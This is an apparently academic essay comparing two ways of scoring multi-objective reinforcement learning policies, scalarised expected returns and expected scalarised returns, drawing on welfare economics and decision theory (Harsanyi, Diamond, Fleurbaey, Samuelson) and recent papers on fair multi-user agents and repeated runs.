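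Subramani and colleagues prove that, for stationary policies, the outer version can express every ranking that the inner version can. A stationary policy chooses its action, possibly at random, based only on the current state. The proof uses a table of how often each policy makes each transition on average, with later occurrences counting for less. A transition is a state, an action and the state that follows. For a stationary policy, this table determines the probability of every possible run, and therefore the ESR score. So a designer can create one reward function for each transition that gives a reward of 1 whenever that transition happens. The average returns are then the entries of the table, and f can calculate the ESR score from them.

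In the three-action task, this would mean one reward per action. The average returns are the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the outer function

f = p₁ log 9 + p₂ log 16 + p₃ log 9

is exactly the ESR score. An SER agent with these three rewards would take action 2 every time.

To imitate ESR, SER could need 100 × 10 × 100 = 100,000 rewards in a modest environment with 100 states and 10 actions, and Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that this may be infeasible. The theorem depends on these extra rewards. With only the designer's two original objectives, SER can't imitate ESR, because an SER agent is indifferent between any two gambles with the same averages.

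The result also fails for policies with memory. Suppose an agent acts twice, each time choosing between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and nothing in the state records its first choice. One policy picks the first action at random and repeats it, so it returns (2, 0) or (0, 2). Another picks the first action at random and then switches, so it always returns (1, 1). Both take each action half the time at each step, so their averages agree on every reward function that depends on single transitions. SER therefore gives them the same score, however many such functions the designer adds. If the utility is the product of the two returns, ESR gives the first policy 0 and the second 1. Subramani and colleagues leave the comparison between inner and outer open for policies with memory, and this example settles it. An ESR agent often needs memory, because what it has already received affects what it should do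 next.

Conversely, SER can express some goals that ESR can't. Subramani and colleagues give the example of making a certain run happen with at least some chosen probability, without caring how far the probability exceeds that threshold. If the run has a return of 1 and every other run has a return of 0, the average return is the probability of the run. For a threshold of 0.5, f can then be 1 when the average is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Under ESR, the designer has to give the run a higher utility than the alternatives to make the agent prefer a 50% chance of it to a 10% chance, but the agent will then also prefer 90% to 50%.

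The threshold goal also breaks independence. The agent prefers certain success to certain failure. But if each is mixed with a 60% chance of failure, the agent is choosing between a 40% chance of success and no chance, and it is indifferent between them. More generally, Subramani and colleagues point out that when only finitely many runs are possible, any ranking of gambles over runs that ESR can't express must violate continuity or independence. Someone who thinks a rational agent should obey both axioms therefore has little use for these extra goals.

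### Attitudes to risk beyond the curve of utility

Other critics reject independence because they think expected utility theory takes too narrow a view of risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but hates to give up a guaranteed minimum. Expected utility theory can explain each choice only if the second cup is worth less than the first, which is false for the second drinker.

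In the 1950s, Maurice Allais found a pattern of choices that no utility function can explain. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference requires 0.1u($5m) to be greater than 0.11u($1m), and the second requires the opposite.

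Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows both preferences. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For a gamble with a utility of b with probability p, and a lower utility of a otherwise, the value is

a + r(p)(b − a).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of the improvement, so the agent is cautious even when its utility is linear. With r(p) = p² and the square root of money as the utility, the agent has Allais's preferences. The 10% chance of $5 million scores about 22 and the 11% chance of $1 million about 12, while the certain $1 million scores 1,000 and the gamble about 992.

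According to *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026), Buchak's justification is that a rational agent takes effective means to its ends. This requires every possible improvement to count in a gamble's favor, but not necessarily in proportion to its probability. Easwaran extends the theory to agents that give infinite weight to some outcomes, such as the worst one. Even these agents respect stochastic dominance, which means they prefer one gamble to another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility and a better chance of reaching some level.

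Even if Buchak is right that breaking independence is not always irrational, this doesn't help SER much. A risk-weighted agent still applies u to each outcome first, and changes only how it averages the results. In the three-action task, the coin flip gives log 9 on either side, so it is worth log 9 for any function r, and the agent prefers action 2. Easwaran shows that the value of a gamble in Buchak's theory always lies between the utilities of its worst and best outcomes. SER gives the coin flip a score of log 25, higher than the utility of any run the coin flip can produce. SER also violates stochastic dominance, because it prefers the coin flip to action 2, which guarantees log 16. Easwaran cites Tarsney's suggestion that respect for stochastic dominance may be the only thing all reasonable decision theories have in common.

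Buchak's theory also violates betweenness. With r(p) = p², an even chance of 100 units of utility or nothing is worth 25, the same as a certain 25. A coin flip between these two options is worth only 18.75, so the agent would strictly prefer either option to the coin flip. Defenders of the theory need an answer to the worry about consistency over time, perhaps one like Machina's.

Buchak's reasons for giving up independence, however, count against SER. She argues that an agent may care more about the spread of its results than the curve of its utility function allows, but an SER agent doesn't care about that spread at all. To defend SER, someone would have to explain why a good average is worth having even when no single run achieves it. One possible explanation, suggested by the mother's coin flip, is that the people affected value their chances.

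## What changes when each objective is a different person's welfare?

When each objective is one person's welfare, SER can be defended on the grounds that people may value their chances of a good outcome. This defence does not apply to objectives such as speed and safety.

Welfare economists call the two orders ex ante and ex post. An ex ante planner, who follows SER, works out each person's average welfare across the possible results and then judges that set of averages. An ex post planner, who follows ESR, judges how good each possible result would be for everyone together and then averages those judgments. According to a famous theorem, the two orders agree for any planner who accepts a few plausible premises.

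### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem comes from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). As Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state it, it has three premises:

- Each person's preferences among gambles obey expected utility theory.
- The planner's preferences among gambles obey it too.
- The planner respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the planner prefers the first.

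It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with positive weights, plus a constant.

To see why, we can measure each person's welfare by the utility function whose average that person maximises. By unanimity, two policies that give everyone the same average welfare are equally good, so the planner's score can depend only on these averages and must have the form F(E[w]), where w is the vector of everyone's welfare. The planner also maximises expected utility, so a half-and-half mixture of two policies scores halfway between them, and each person's average welfare under the mixture is halfway between too. F at the midpoint of any two vectors of average welfare therefore equals the midpoint of its values at those vectors, and the same reasoning applies to mixtures in other proportions. Only a linear function plus a constant has this property. The second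 half of the unanimity premise makes the weights positive.

So the planner must follow SER to respect unanimity and ESR to satisfy expected utility theory. Only a weighted sum meets both requirements, and with a weighted sum the order of averaging and combining makes no difference.

The result depends on the scale used for welfare. Amartya Sen objected that the function whose average a person maximises need not measure that person's welfare. Suppose a delivery company scores its agent on the number of deliveries to each customer, and each customer ranks gambles by the average square root of the number they receive. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the company should add up the square roots in each run and average the totals. If welfare is measured in deliveries, this is ESR with a concave utility function, and averaging the deliveries first could lead to a different policy.

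The theorem also fails if people disagree about probabilities. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, one person thinks an event has a probability of 0.6 and another thinks it has a probability of 0.4. Under a proposed bet, the first person gains 20 if the event happens and loses 10 if it doesn't, while the second loses 10 if it happens and gains 20 if it doesn't. Each expects to gain 8, so they both want the bet, but only because they disagree about the event's probability. Apart from degenerate cases, no planner can satisfy all three premises when two people differ in both beliefs and tastes. This matters less in reinforcement learning, where the agent usually averages everyone's returns over the same runs.

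### Diamond's coin flip

A weighted sum ignores how welfare is distributed. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that this is a mistake, using a simple example. A planner has one indivisible good, worth 1 to whoever gets it, and can either give it to Ann or flip a coin between Ann and Bob. Writing Ann's welfare first, giving it to Ann yields (1, 0), while the coin flip yields either (1, 0) or (0, 1). With equal weights, the sum is 1 in every case, so Harsanyi's planner is indifferent. Diamond thought the coin flip was better because it gives Bob a "fair shake", and concluded that a planner should not have to maximise expected utility.

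This amounts to an argument for SER. The average welfare is (1, 0) if Ann gets the good and (½, ½) if the planner flips a coin, so an SER planner whose utility function favors balance will flip the coin. An ESR planner who treats Ann and Bob alike gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same utility, so a coin flip between them has the same expected utility and the planner can't prefer it. Making the utility function more averse to inequality doesn't change this, because the two results are equally unequal.

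Harsanyi replied that a planner should be as rational as anyone else. As Sen pointed out, this assumes that expected utility theory is the right standard for a planner. Harsanyi also argued that Ann and Bob have already had equal chances in the "great lottery of life", which might have given either of them the other's place. If that lottery is included, giving the good to Ann is as fair as flipping a coin. But this argument would excuse almost any inequality, since nobody chooses who they are born as. It also makes fairness depend on when the averaging starts, the same difficulty that arose for SER agents in general.

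Another reply, from *Social welfare functions and fairness*, is that Diamond's coin flip is a procedure for choosing who gets the good and only looks like one of the uncertain prospects the planner is choosing among. On this view, Diamond found a reason to use fair procedures, but little reason for a planner to take any particular attitude toward uncertainty. A designer who accepts this still needs to decide how to score a policy that flips coins, because in reinforcement learning the procedure is part of the policy.

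The case against SER is that the coin flip always leaves someone with nothing. This may be unavoidable with an indivisible good, but suppose the planner could also give each person half. An SER planner would be indifferent between the equal split and the coin flip, because both give each person ½ on average. Bob's fair chance is a reason to prefer the coin flip to giving Ann the good, but it is much harder to see why it should make the coin flip as good as sharing, which leaves nobody with nothing.

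### One curve in two places

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Adler, Bossert and colleagues trace the discussion of it to a 1991 lecture by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Its usual formula passes each person's welfare through an increasing concave function g and adds up the results. Under uncertainty, g can go in either of two places:

ex ante prioritarianism: maximise Σᵢ g(E[wᵢ])

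ex post prioritarianism: maximise E[Σᵢ g(wᵢ)].

If u(w) is the sum of the g(wᵢ), the first formula is SER and the second is ESR.

The two formulas give opposite rankings in an example that Mongin and Pivato take from the law professors Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico. The planner can choose a sure (3, 1) or a coin flip between (4, 0) and (0, 4). Let g be the square root. The sure option scores √3 + √1, or about 2.73, on both formulas. The coin flip gives each person an average of 2, so its ex ante score is 2√2, or about 2.83. Its ex post score is only 2, because either result leaves one person with 4 and the other with 0.

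The ex ante planner therefore chooses the coin flip, despite ranking (3, 1) above both of its possible results. This violates dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if its result is better however chance turns out. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) gives a more concrete example. Suppose climate change will either help people at extreme latitudes and harm people at low ones, or do the reverse, and either way the final distribution of well-being will be much worse than without climate change. If the possible gains and losses leave each person's average well-being unchanged, an ex ante planner considers climate change harmless despite knowing that it will make the distribution much worse.

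The ex post planner respects dominance but can violate unanimity. Mongin and Pivato compare a coin flip between (9, 81) and (81, 9) with one between (25, 64) and (64, 25). Each person averages 45 in the first and 44.5 in the second, so both prefer the first. But if the planner adds the square roots of the two people's welfare, either outcome of the first flip gives 3 + 9 = 12, and either outcome of the second gives 5 + 8 = 13. The planner therefore picks the second, against both people's preference, because its outcomes are less unequal.

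Someone who cares about equality might accept that, but Fleurbaey objects that this formula overrides people's shared preferences even when inequality is impossible. For example, a planner might have to choose between a sure (4.5, 4.5) and a coin flip between (1, 1) and (9, 9). Both people prefer the coin flip because it gives each of them 5 on average, and they will be equally well off whichever way it lands. The ex post score is 4 for the coin flip and about 4.24 for the sure option, so the planner chooses the sure option. The curve g was meant to express concern for the worse off, but here it only makes the planner more risk-averse than the people are.

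Adler and Sanchirico still favor judging equity by results, writing that "Policymakers should focus on the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects." They note that this typically means spending more to prevent disasters such as pandemics and terrorist attacks, which expose everyone to a small chance of harm but hurt a few people very badly.

### Fleurbaey's response

Fleurbaey keeps the ex post order but changes the utility function. For any distribution of welfare, there is a level that would be just as good if everyone had it. This is the equally distributed equivalent:

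e(w) = g⁻¹((1/n) Σᵢ g(wᵢ)),

where n is the number of people and g⁻¹ undoes g. With the square root, for instance, the roots of (4, 0) are 2 and 0, which average 1, and 1 squared is 1. So (4, 0) is as good as (1, 1). The planner maximises the average of e.

If everyone has the same welfare x, e equals x. The planner therefore takes the gamble between (1, 1) and (9, 9), as both people want, because it scores 5 and the alternative scores 4.5. When people's welfare is unequal, e is lower than their average welfare, so the planner still dislikes inequality.

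Fleurbaey derives this rule by requiring the planner to respect dominance, unanimity when there is no risk, and unanimity when everyone is certain to end up equal. By dominance, the planner can replace each possible result with its equally distributed equivalent without changing the option's value. Everyone then faces the same gamble and will be equally well off, so the planner should follow their shared preference for the highest average. If the planner's ranking is also continuous, it must be a ranking by E[e(w)].

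The table compares the three rules on four ways to distribute a good, again with the square root as g.

| Policy | Ex ante prioritarian | Ex post prioritarian | Fleurbaey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann: (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Coin flip: (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1.41 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Both or neither: (1, 1) or (0, 0) | 1.41 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Equal split: (½, ½) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.5 |

The ex post prioritarian is indifferent between the coin flip, which always leaves one person with nothing, and the both-or-neither gamble, which never creates inequality. This is because a sum with one term per person does not depend on whether people's fortunes rise and fall together. Fleurbaey's rule does depend on this, so it ranks a hazard certain to kill one unknown person as worse than one equally likely to kill two people or nobody. Many people instead fear the larger disaster more. Fleurbaey thinks they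 are worrying about what a catastrophe would do to later generations, whom the planner should count separately.

Fleurbaey's planner still overrides unanimity when one coin toss gives (9, 81) or (81, 9) and another gives (25, 64) or (64, 25). Both people prefer the first, but the planner scores it 36 and the second 42.25. Fleurbaey argues that the two people agree only because they don't know how the coin will land. If they knew, one would want the first option and the other the second. The planner doesn't know who will win either, but already knows how unequal the result will be, and so has little reason to defer to preferences that depend on ignorance. This seems a good reply when the final distribution is known in advance.

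Fleurbaey's rule works less well when only one person takes a risk. Suppose Bob has 2 whatever happens, and Ann can have either a sure 2 or a coin flip between 4.4 and nothing. The coin flip is better for Ann, because it averages 2.2, and makes no difference to Bob. But under Fleurbaey's rule with the square root, the coin flip scores about 1.79 and the sure option scores 2, because Ann might end up worse off than Bob. Fleurbaey proves that a planner who respects dominance can't avoid this problem without giving up aversion to inequality altogether. He acknowledges that the welfare of people long dead could affect the evaluation of present risks in the same way. He finds this less strange than it sounds, since many people think we should avoid risks that could leave our descendants worse off than our ancestors.

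Diamond's objection also still applies to Fleurbaey's rule, which gives 0.25 both to the coin flip and to handing the good to Ann. Fleurbaey sets the objection aside by assuming that the welfare numbers already include any value people place on a fair chance, and leaves an explicit theory of that value to future work.

A designer who wants to give chances some weight can mix the two orders, as Thibault Gajdos and Eric Maurin proposed in a more general form. Averaging the two prioritarian scores gives 1 for handing the good to Ann, 1.21 for the coin flip and 1.41 for the equal split. This ranking fits both Diamond's intuition and the ex post one. Fleurbaey objects that such mixtures combine the drawbacks of both approaches, and they can indeed violate dominance in some cases and unanimity in others.

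### Agents that serve several users

The same dispute has reappeared in reinforcement learning, where each objective can be a different user's reward. Fan and colleagues, who maximise the expected geometric mean of the users' returns, argue for ESR with an example much like Diamond's. One policy returns (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always returns slightly less than ½ to each user. Under SER, the first policy ranks higher because each user's average return is ½, which gives it a score of ½. Under ESR, the second ranks higher because the first leaves one user with nothing in every run and so scores 0.

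Their utility function also fits Fleurbaey's theory, although they don't derive it from that theory. If g is the logarithm, the equally distributed equivalent is the geometric mean, so an agent that maximises the expected geometric mean follows Fleurbaey's rule. An agent that maximises the expected sum of logarithms is instead an ex post prioritarian and will refuse some gambles that all its users want.

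ESR makes the agent's task much harder. Fan and colleagues prove this with a problem in which an agent hands out indivisible items one at a time to users who value them differently. Even with no randomness in the environment, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected geometric mean unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false. Under SER, an efficient algorithm can find the best policy because a 30% chance of an item counts the same as 30% of the item, which makes the items in effect divisible. The ex post planner objects to SER because it treats chances as shares in this way.

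An ESR agent also has to remember what each user has received. Suppose one of n users, chosen at random, receives one unit, and the agent then gives one unit to everyone except a user of its choice. An agent with memory leaves out the user who already has a unit, so everyone ends up with 1 and the geometric mean is 1. An agent without memory guesses that user correctly with probability 1/n. Otherwise, someone gets nothing and the geometric mean is 0.

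Fan and colleagues' method, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a table that estimates each user's future rewards for every state and action. To choose an action, the agent adds these estimates to what each user has received so far, applies the welfare function to the totals, and takes the action with the highest result. Users who have received little tend to get priority.

This only approximates ESR, because the table stores average future rewards. Suppose one action led to (1, 0) or (0, 1) at random, and another always gave (0.4, 0.4). At the start of a run, ignoring discounting, the agent would value the first action at ½ and the second at 0.4, so it would choose the first, which always leaves one user with nothing. The agent avoids this mistake in Fan and colleagues' example because the randomness there comes from the policy, so it can compare (1, 0) and (0, 1) separately with the balanced option.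 Fan and colleagues prove that the table converges, but convergence doesn't guarantee that the resulting policy is the best.

Welfare Q-Learning worked well in Fan and colleagues' experiments. In the first, a simulated taxi serves several routes but can carry only one passenger at a time. Welfare Q-Learning achieved the highest geometric mean of all the methods tested and the second-highest total reward. An agent that maximized a weighted sum had the highest total, because it favored the shortest routes, but it had the lowest geometric mean, even with the best weights they found. Ignoring past rewards when choosing actions lowered both scores.

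In the second experiment, an agent gathers gold, gems and swords. The weighted-sum agent mostly neglected swords. When the reward for swords was raised to 50, it gathered swords and neglected gems instead. Welfare Q-Learning kept roughly the same balance in both cases, since multiplying one user's rewards by a constant scales every policy's geometric mean equally.

*Fairness in Cooperative Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning using Expected Utility* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument for ESR to teams. In its example, power plants supply different districts of a city, and every district needs enough power each day, not just on average. The agents all receive the same reward vector, so fairness is between objectives, such as the districts, rather than between agents.

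In one example, two agents can act together to get a sure (5, 5), or randomise evenly between joint actions that return (11, 0) and (0, 11). With the product as the utility function, the sure option scores 25 under both SER and ESR, while the random one scores 30.25 under SER and 0 under ESR. The agents would need a shared coin to carry out the random policy, which scores higher under SER. If each flipped its own, they would sometimes choose clashing actions, and the average return on each objective would fall from 5.5 to 4.25.

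The product, which Chouaki and colleagues also call "Nash social welfare", is an odd choice for a fair agent under ESR. It gives a sure (6, 6) a score of 36 and a coin flip between (0, 0) and (9, 9) an average score of 40.5, so the agent would take the coin flip even though it lowers each person's average welfare from 6 to 4.5. This makes the agent more reckless than the people affected, whereas Fleurbaey complained of a planner who is more cautious than they are.

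In the main method, Dec-EUPG, each agent learns its own policy and chooses actions based on what it has observed and the team's total rewards so far. After each run, it adjusts its policy according to the utility of the whole run's return. In practice, an agent may not know the team's total, so in a second version, agents tell each other what they have collected whenever they are close enough to communicate.

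They tested the first version on a delivery task with three agents and three types of household. The agents can make nine deliveries between them, so the best possible product is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and the next best is 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The agents averaged about 25. Chouaki and colleagues conclude that the learned policies must be fair, but an average of 25 only shows that at least a third of runs ended in an equal division. For a method meant to guarantee fairness in every run, the proportion of fair runs would be more informative than the average. On a resource-gathering task, the version with communication did somewhat worse than agents that knew the true totals, but better than agents that ignored past rewards.

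Neither group trained an agent to maximise the same welfare function under SER for comparison. Their experiments show that agents can learn balanced behavior under ESR or something close to it, and that weighted sums are bad at producing such behavior. The case for ESR over SER therefore rests on the worked examples.

Other researchers agree with Diamond. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, use SER with a welfare function that gives more weight to users who are worse off, and at one extreme counts only the worst-off user. They prove that there is always an optimal policy without memory, which makes training simpler, but it may have to randomise because this can be fairer. They also note the usual drawback that a policy that is best at the start of a run may no longer be best from a state the agent reaches later.

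Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, criticise Fan and colleagues directly. They write that maximising expected welfare "cannot theoretically ensure fairness" because the welfare function is nonlinear, and that a designer has to maximise the welfare of the expected returns instead. Nonlinearity explains why the two orders differ, but not why SER is the fair one. To show that, they would need an argument like Diamond's that users are entitled to equal chances, and a reason why a customer who never gets a delivery in a given run should be satisfied with having had an equal chance.

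## Does it matter whether a policy runs once or many times?

When a policy runs many times, a customer who gets no delivery in one run may get one in the next. Reinforcement learning researchers therefore usually advise using SER if the average over many runs matters to the user, and ESR if the result of a single run matters.

Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with a patient and a mining company. The patient goes through a treatment plan once and cares how it turns out that time, while the company supplies several resources to its customers and cares about the average amount of each. Mertens and colleagues describe a company that edits large numbers of videos on its servers every day, so it cares about average power use, throughput and delay. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, contrast a search for a good neural network design,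 which engineers run once, with a traffic-light controller, which runs repeatedly.

The advice gives sensible answers for the patient and the mine, but the number of runs turns out to be an unreliable guide.

### Averaging over several runs

The case for SER rests on the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent runs is almost certain to be close to the expectation. Suppose a user's utility depends on the average return over N runs. An agent that maximises expected utility then maximises

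E[u((G⁽¹⁾ + … + G⁽ᴺ⁾)/N)],

where G⁽¹⁾ is the return of the first run, and so on. With N = 1, this is ESR. As N grows, the average settles down to E[G], and for a continuous u and bounded returns the score approaches u(E[G]), which is SER. SER is therefore ESR on a longer timescale, with the whole series of runs treated as one.

With the sum of logs as the utility, one run of the coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9) in Kim and colleagues' three-action task always gives log 9. Two runs match half the time, which again gives log 9. The other half of the time they differ, so they average (5, 5) and give log 25. The expected utility of two runs is ½ log 9 + ½ log 25 = log 15, still just below the log 16 that the agent gets from always taking action 2.

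| Runs averaged | Coin flip in each run | Action 2 in each run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 2.71 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 2.91 | 2.77 |
| 10 | 3.15 | 2.77 |
| No limit | 3.22 | 2.77 |

So three runs are enough to make the coin flip the better policy here.

How quickly the gap closes depends on u. Averaging N independent runs divides every variance and covariance by N, so for a smooth u the gap between SER and the N-run score shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. In *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) study objectives that depend on how often the agent takes each action in each state. They prove that if such an objective is curved enough everywhere, the gap is at least proportional to the variance of one run divided by N, so it can't shrink much faster than 1/N.

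A policy's score over n runs approaches its SER score more slowly when u has a sharp corner. Under the minimum rule, action 2 scores 4 and the coin flip has an SER score of 5. But the coin flip scores only 1 over one run and 3 over two, and it takes ten runs to overtake action 2. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound that covers such cases. If a designer optimises for infinitely many runs but the policy will run only n times, the resulting loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

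Only the runs after deployment count. Mutti and colleagues point out that a developer may train a robot in a simulator and then judge it on a single episode in the real world, and that an investor can deploy a trading strategy only once. In either case, training over many episodes doesn't justify using SER.

One very long run also can't always replace many short ones. Mutti and colleagues had suggested that the difference would fade if runs went on forever, but a long run evens out the agent's time between states only if the agent keeps getting new chances to move. Santos and colleagues give a simple counterexample in which the agent moves to one of two states at the start and stays there, so it never balances its time between them, however long the run lasts.

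If a user cares about the average over several runs, an agent can usually do better than flipping a coin. An agent that remembers the previous run can alternate between actions 1 and 3, which guarantees an average of (5, 5) after two runs and the full SER score of log 25. So a designer who chooses SER because the policy will run many times should consider treating the series as one long run and giving the agent a memory of it.

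### When repetition doesn't help

In their practical guide, Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter who plans the same journey every day. SER is appropriate if the employer lets early arrivals make up for late ones, but ESR is appropriate if the employer fines the commuter for each late arrival. The policy runs equally often in both cases, so the choice depends on whether a good run can compensate for a bad one.

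The law of large numbers applies to the strict employer too, but it leads to ESR. When utility falls on each run separately, the user's average utility over N runs is

(u(G⁽¹⁾) + … + u(G⁽ᴺ⁾))/N,

which approaches E[u(G)]. The coin flip gives log 9 every time, so after a thousand runs the average utility is still log 9.

A hospital may use the same treatment policy on thousands of patients, but one patient's easy recovery doesn't help another who has severe side effects. Cassimon and colleagues justify SER for traffic lights by saying that the controller must route traffic well "consistently". That is closer to an argument for ESR, since SER ignores variation between runs.

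Repetition also fails to help when the runs share a common cause. If one coin toss decides every run, the average is (9, 1) or (1, 9) however many runs there are, and the score stays at log 9. In a milder case, all the runs come out the same way with probability q and are independent otherwise. Over a very long series, the coin flip then scores q log 9 + (1 − q) log 25, which beats action 2 only if q is below about 0.44. Copies of one trained policy are a likely example of runs with a common cause, since they share whatever mistakes it learned, so a thousand copies may provide far fewer than a thousand independent chances.

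Finally, one bad run can end the series. Suppose a delivery robot has a 1% chance of wrecking itself on each run. Its average return per run may be high, but it has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 runs. The designer needs to count the deliveries a wrecked robot will never make, which again means treating the series as a single run.

### Samuelson's bets

A well-known warning in economics against trusting in large numbers comes from Paul Samuelson's 1963 paper *Risk and Uncertainty*. Samuelson had offered some colleagues a bet on a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take 100 such bets. Together, the 100 bets do look attractive. Stefánsson notes in *Is risk aversion irrational?* that they win $5,000 on average and have only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money.

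Samuelson proved that someone who maximises expected utility can't have both preferences, provided they would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach during the series. Stefánsson's version works backwards. Whatever happens in the first 99 bets, the colleague would refuse the hundredth. That leaves the ninety-ninth as the last bet, so he would refuse it too, and so on back to the first.

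Samuelson thought the colleague had confused adding risks with subdividing them. A hundred full-size bets make the average result per bet steadier, but the colleague wins or loses the total, and he could lose $10,000. To subdivide the risk, he should have asked for 100 bets that each risked $1 to win $2.

A utility function of −e^(−x/200), where x is the amount won in dollars, shows the difference:

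- no bet: −1
- one bet of $100 against $200: −1.008
- 100 bets of $100 against $200: −2.29
- 100 bets of $1 against $2: −0.78

This person should refuse the single bet, refuse the hundred full-size bets even more firmly, and accept the hundred small ones.

The N-run formula above subdivides in the same way, because it divides the total by N. With a sum of logs, this doesn't change how policies rank, since dividing every return by N subtracts the same constant from every policy's score. But if absolute amounts matter, as they do with a debt or a safe dose of a toxin, a user who is affected by the total of many runs may have no reason to use SER.

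The condition about wealth matters too. The agent with the logarithmic utility refuses the coin flip if it has nothing and will run only once. But if it already has (10, 10), the flip leads to (19, 11) or (11, 19), with a product of 209 either way, while action 2 leads to (14, 14), with a product of 196. It then prefers the flip, so Samuelson's theorem doesn't apply to it. Samuelson acknowledged such exceptions, and *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) showed that people who maximise expected utility quite often accept a long series of good bets that they would refuse one at a time.

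Other critics side with the colleague against expected utility theory. Stefánsson quotes Lola Lopes, who calls the colleague's choice "eminently sensible", and Matthew Rabin, who calls Samuelson's conclusion "crazy". Stefánsson himself replies that the proof needs a principle called event-wise dominance, which says that if you would prefer one option to another after learning the result of an uncertain event, whatever the result, you should prefer it now. Samuelson's proof applies this principle to the results of the earlier bets. People who think expected utility theory is too restrictive about risk have reason to reject the principle, so the proof won't persuade them that the colleague is irrational.

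Even if the colleague is rational, his preferences are not those of an SER agent. He wants a hundred bets before he trusts the average. When money is the only objective and utility increases with money, an SER agent maximises its average winnings, so it would take the single bet.

### One run for the user, many for the designer

People can also disagree about how many runs there are. Thoma (*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, 2022) imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its team to one of two accidents. The team would certainly save one person at the first, and would have an even chance of saving three people or nobody at the second. Many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

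But the designer of the system may be deciding a hundred such cases at once. If they are independent, the cautious policy saves 100 people and the risky one saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma's other example is a self-driving car that has a 0.3% chance of killing one person if it stays in its lane and a 0.1% chance of killing two if it changes lanes. Over 100,000 independent cases, always staying kills 300 people on average, while always changing kills 200 on average and has about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

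Thoma concludes that an agent should sometimes be risk-averse when it acts for its individual user, but should be risk-neutral when it acts for its designer or a regulator. Someone has to decide whom the agent acts for, because the same agent can't follow both policies.

The designer's view seems right for deaths, which add up across people. It is less convincing for something like comfort, where one passenger's smooth ride doesn't make up for another's rough one. The numbers also depend on the cases being independent. If every car has the same sensor fault, the designer faces something much closer to one large gamble.

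### Three workers and three toxic tasks

Mertens and colleagues argue that the choice between one run and many is often a false one, because the same reward can matter on several timescales. A large dose of a toxin can injure someone within a day, while smaller doses can do harm if they build up over a month or over years. They tested this with a simulated company that has to assign three workers to three toxic tasks every day for 30 days. More skilled workers absorb less of the toxin. Before random variation, the daily doses are:

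| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Worker 2 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Worker 3 | 56 | 20 | 8 |

Each worker's dose is a separate objective. An S-shaped curve converts the dose into a utility near 1 for a safe dose and near 0 for a dangerous one, with the midpoint at 25 for a day or 400 for a month. The agent then adds up the three workers' utilities. One agent applied the curve to each worker's daily dose, another to each worker's monthly total (ESR), and a third to each worker's average monthly total over many months (SER). Mertens and colleagues trained each agent with a different algorithm, using three random seeds.

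The per-day agent mostly avoided switching and kept workers on tasks that suited their skills. The ESR agent rotated the workers, which kept everyone's monthly total near 400, but their exposure sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The SER agent rotated workers 1 and 2 to keep them below the limit, at the expense of worker 3, the least experienced. Its monthly totals also varied more. Mertens and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that accounting for long-term exposure would spread the toxin as evenly as possible.

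They take the contrast as evidence that SER is unsuitable when risk matters, but their own utility function doesn't support this. A worker whose monthly total is near 400 has a utility of about ½, so keeping all three workers near 400 scores about 1.5. Leaving worker 3 on task 1 all month scores about 1.95, because the other two are almost perfectly safe. Month-to-month variation is too small to reverse this, so an ideal ESR agent would also leave worker 3 on task 1. Even never switching would score about 1.8. The rotation may therefore come from the algorithm that trained the ESR agent rather than from ESR itself.

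The shape of the utility curve explains the sacrifice of worker 3 better than the order of averaging and combining does. Once worker 3's exposure is far above the limit, the utility is close to zero, so further exposure barely lowers it.

The argument for combining timescales doesn't depend on this result. Never switching suits the daily limit, but it gives worker 1 about 525 units a month, well above the monthly limit. Mertens and colleagues also mention radiotherapy, where doctors limit the dose in each session to protect healthy organs but need a total high enough to kill the tumour. Some timescales fall between ESR and SER. For example, toxicologists study exposure of up to 90 days, which would be three runs of the monthly policy.

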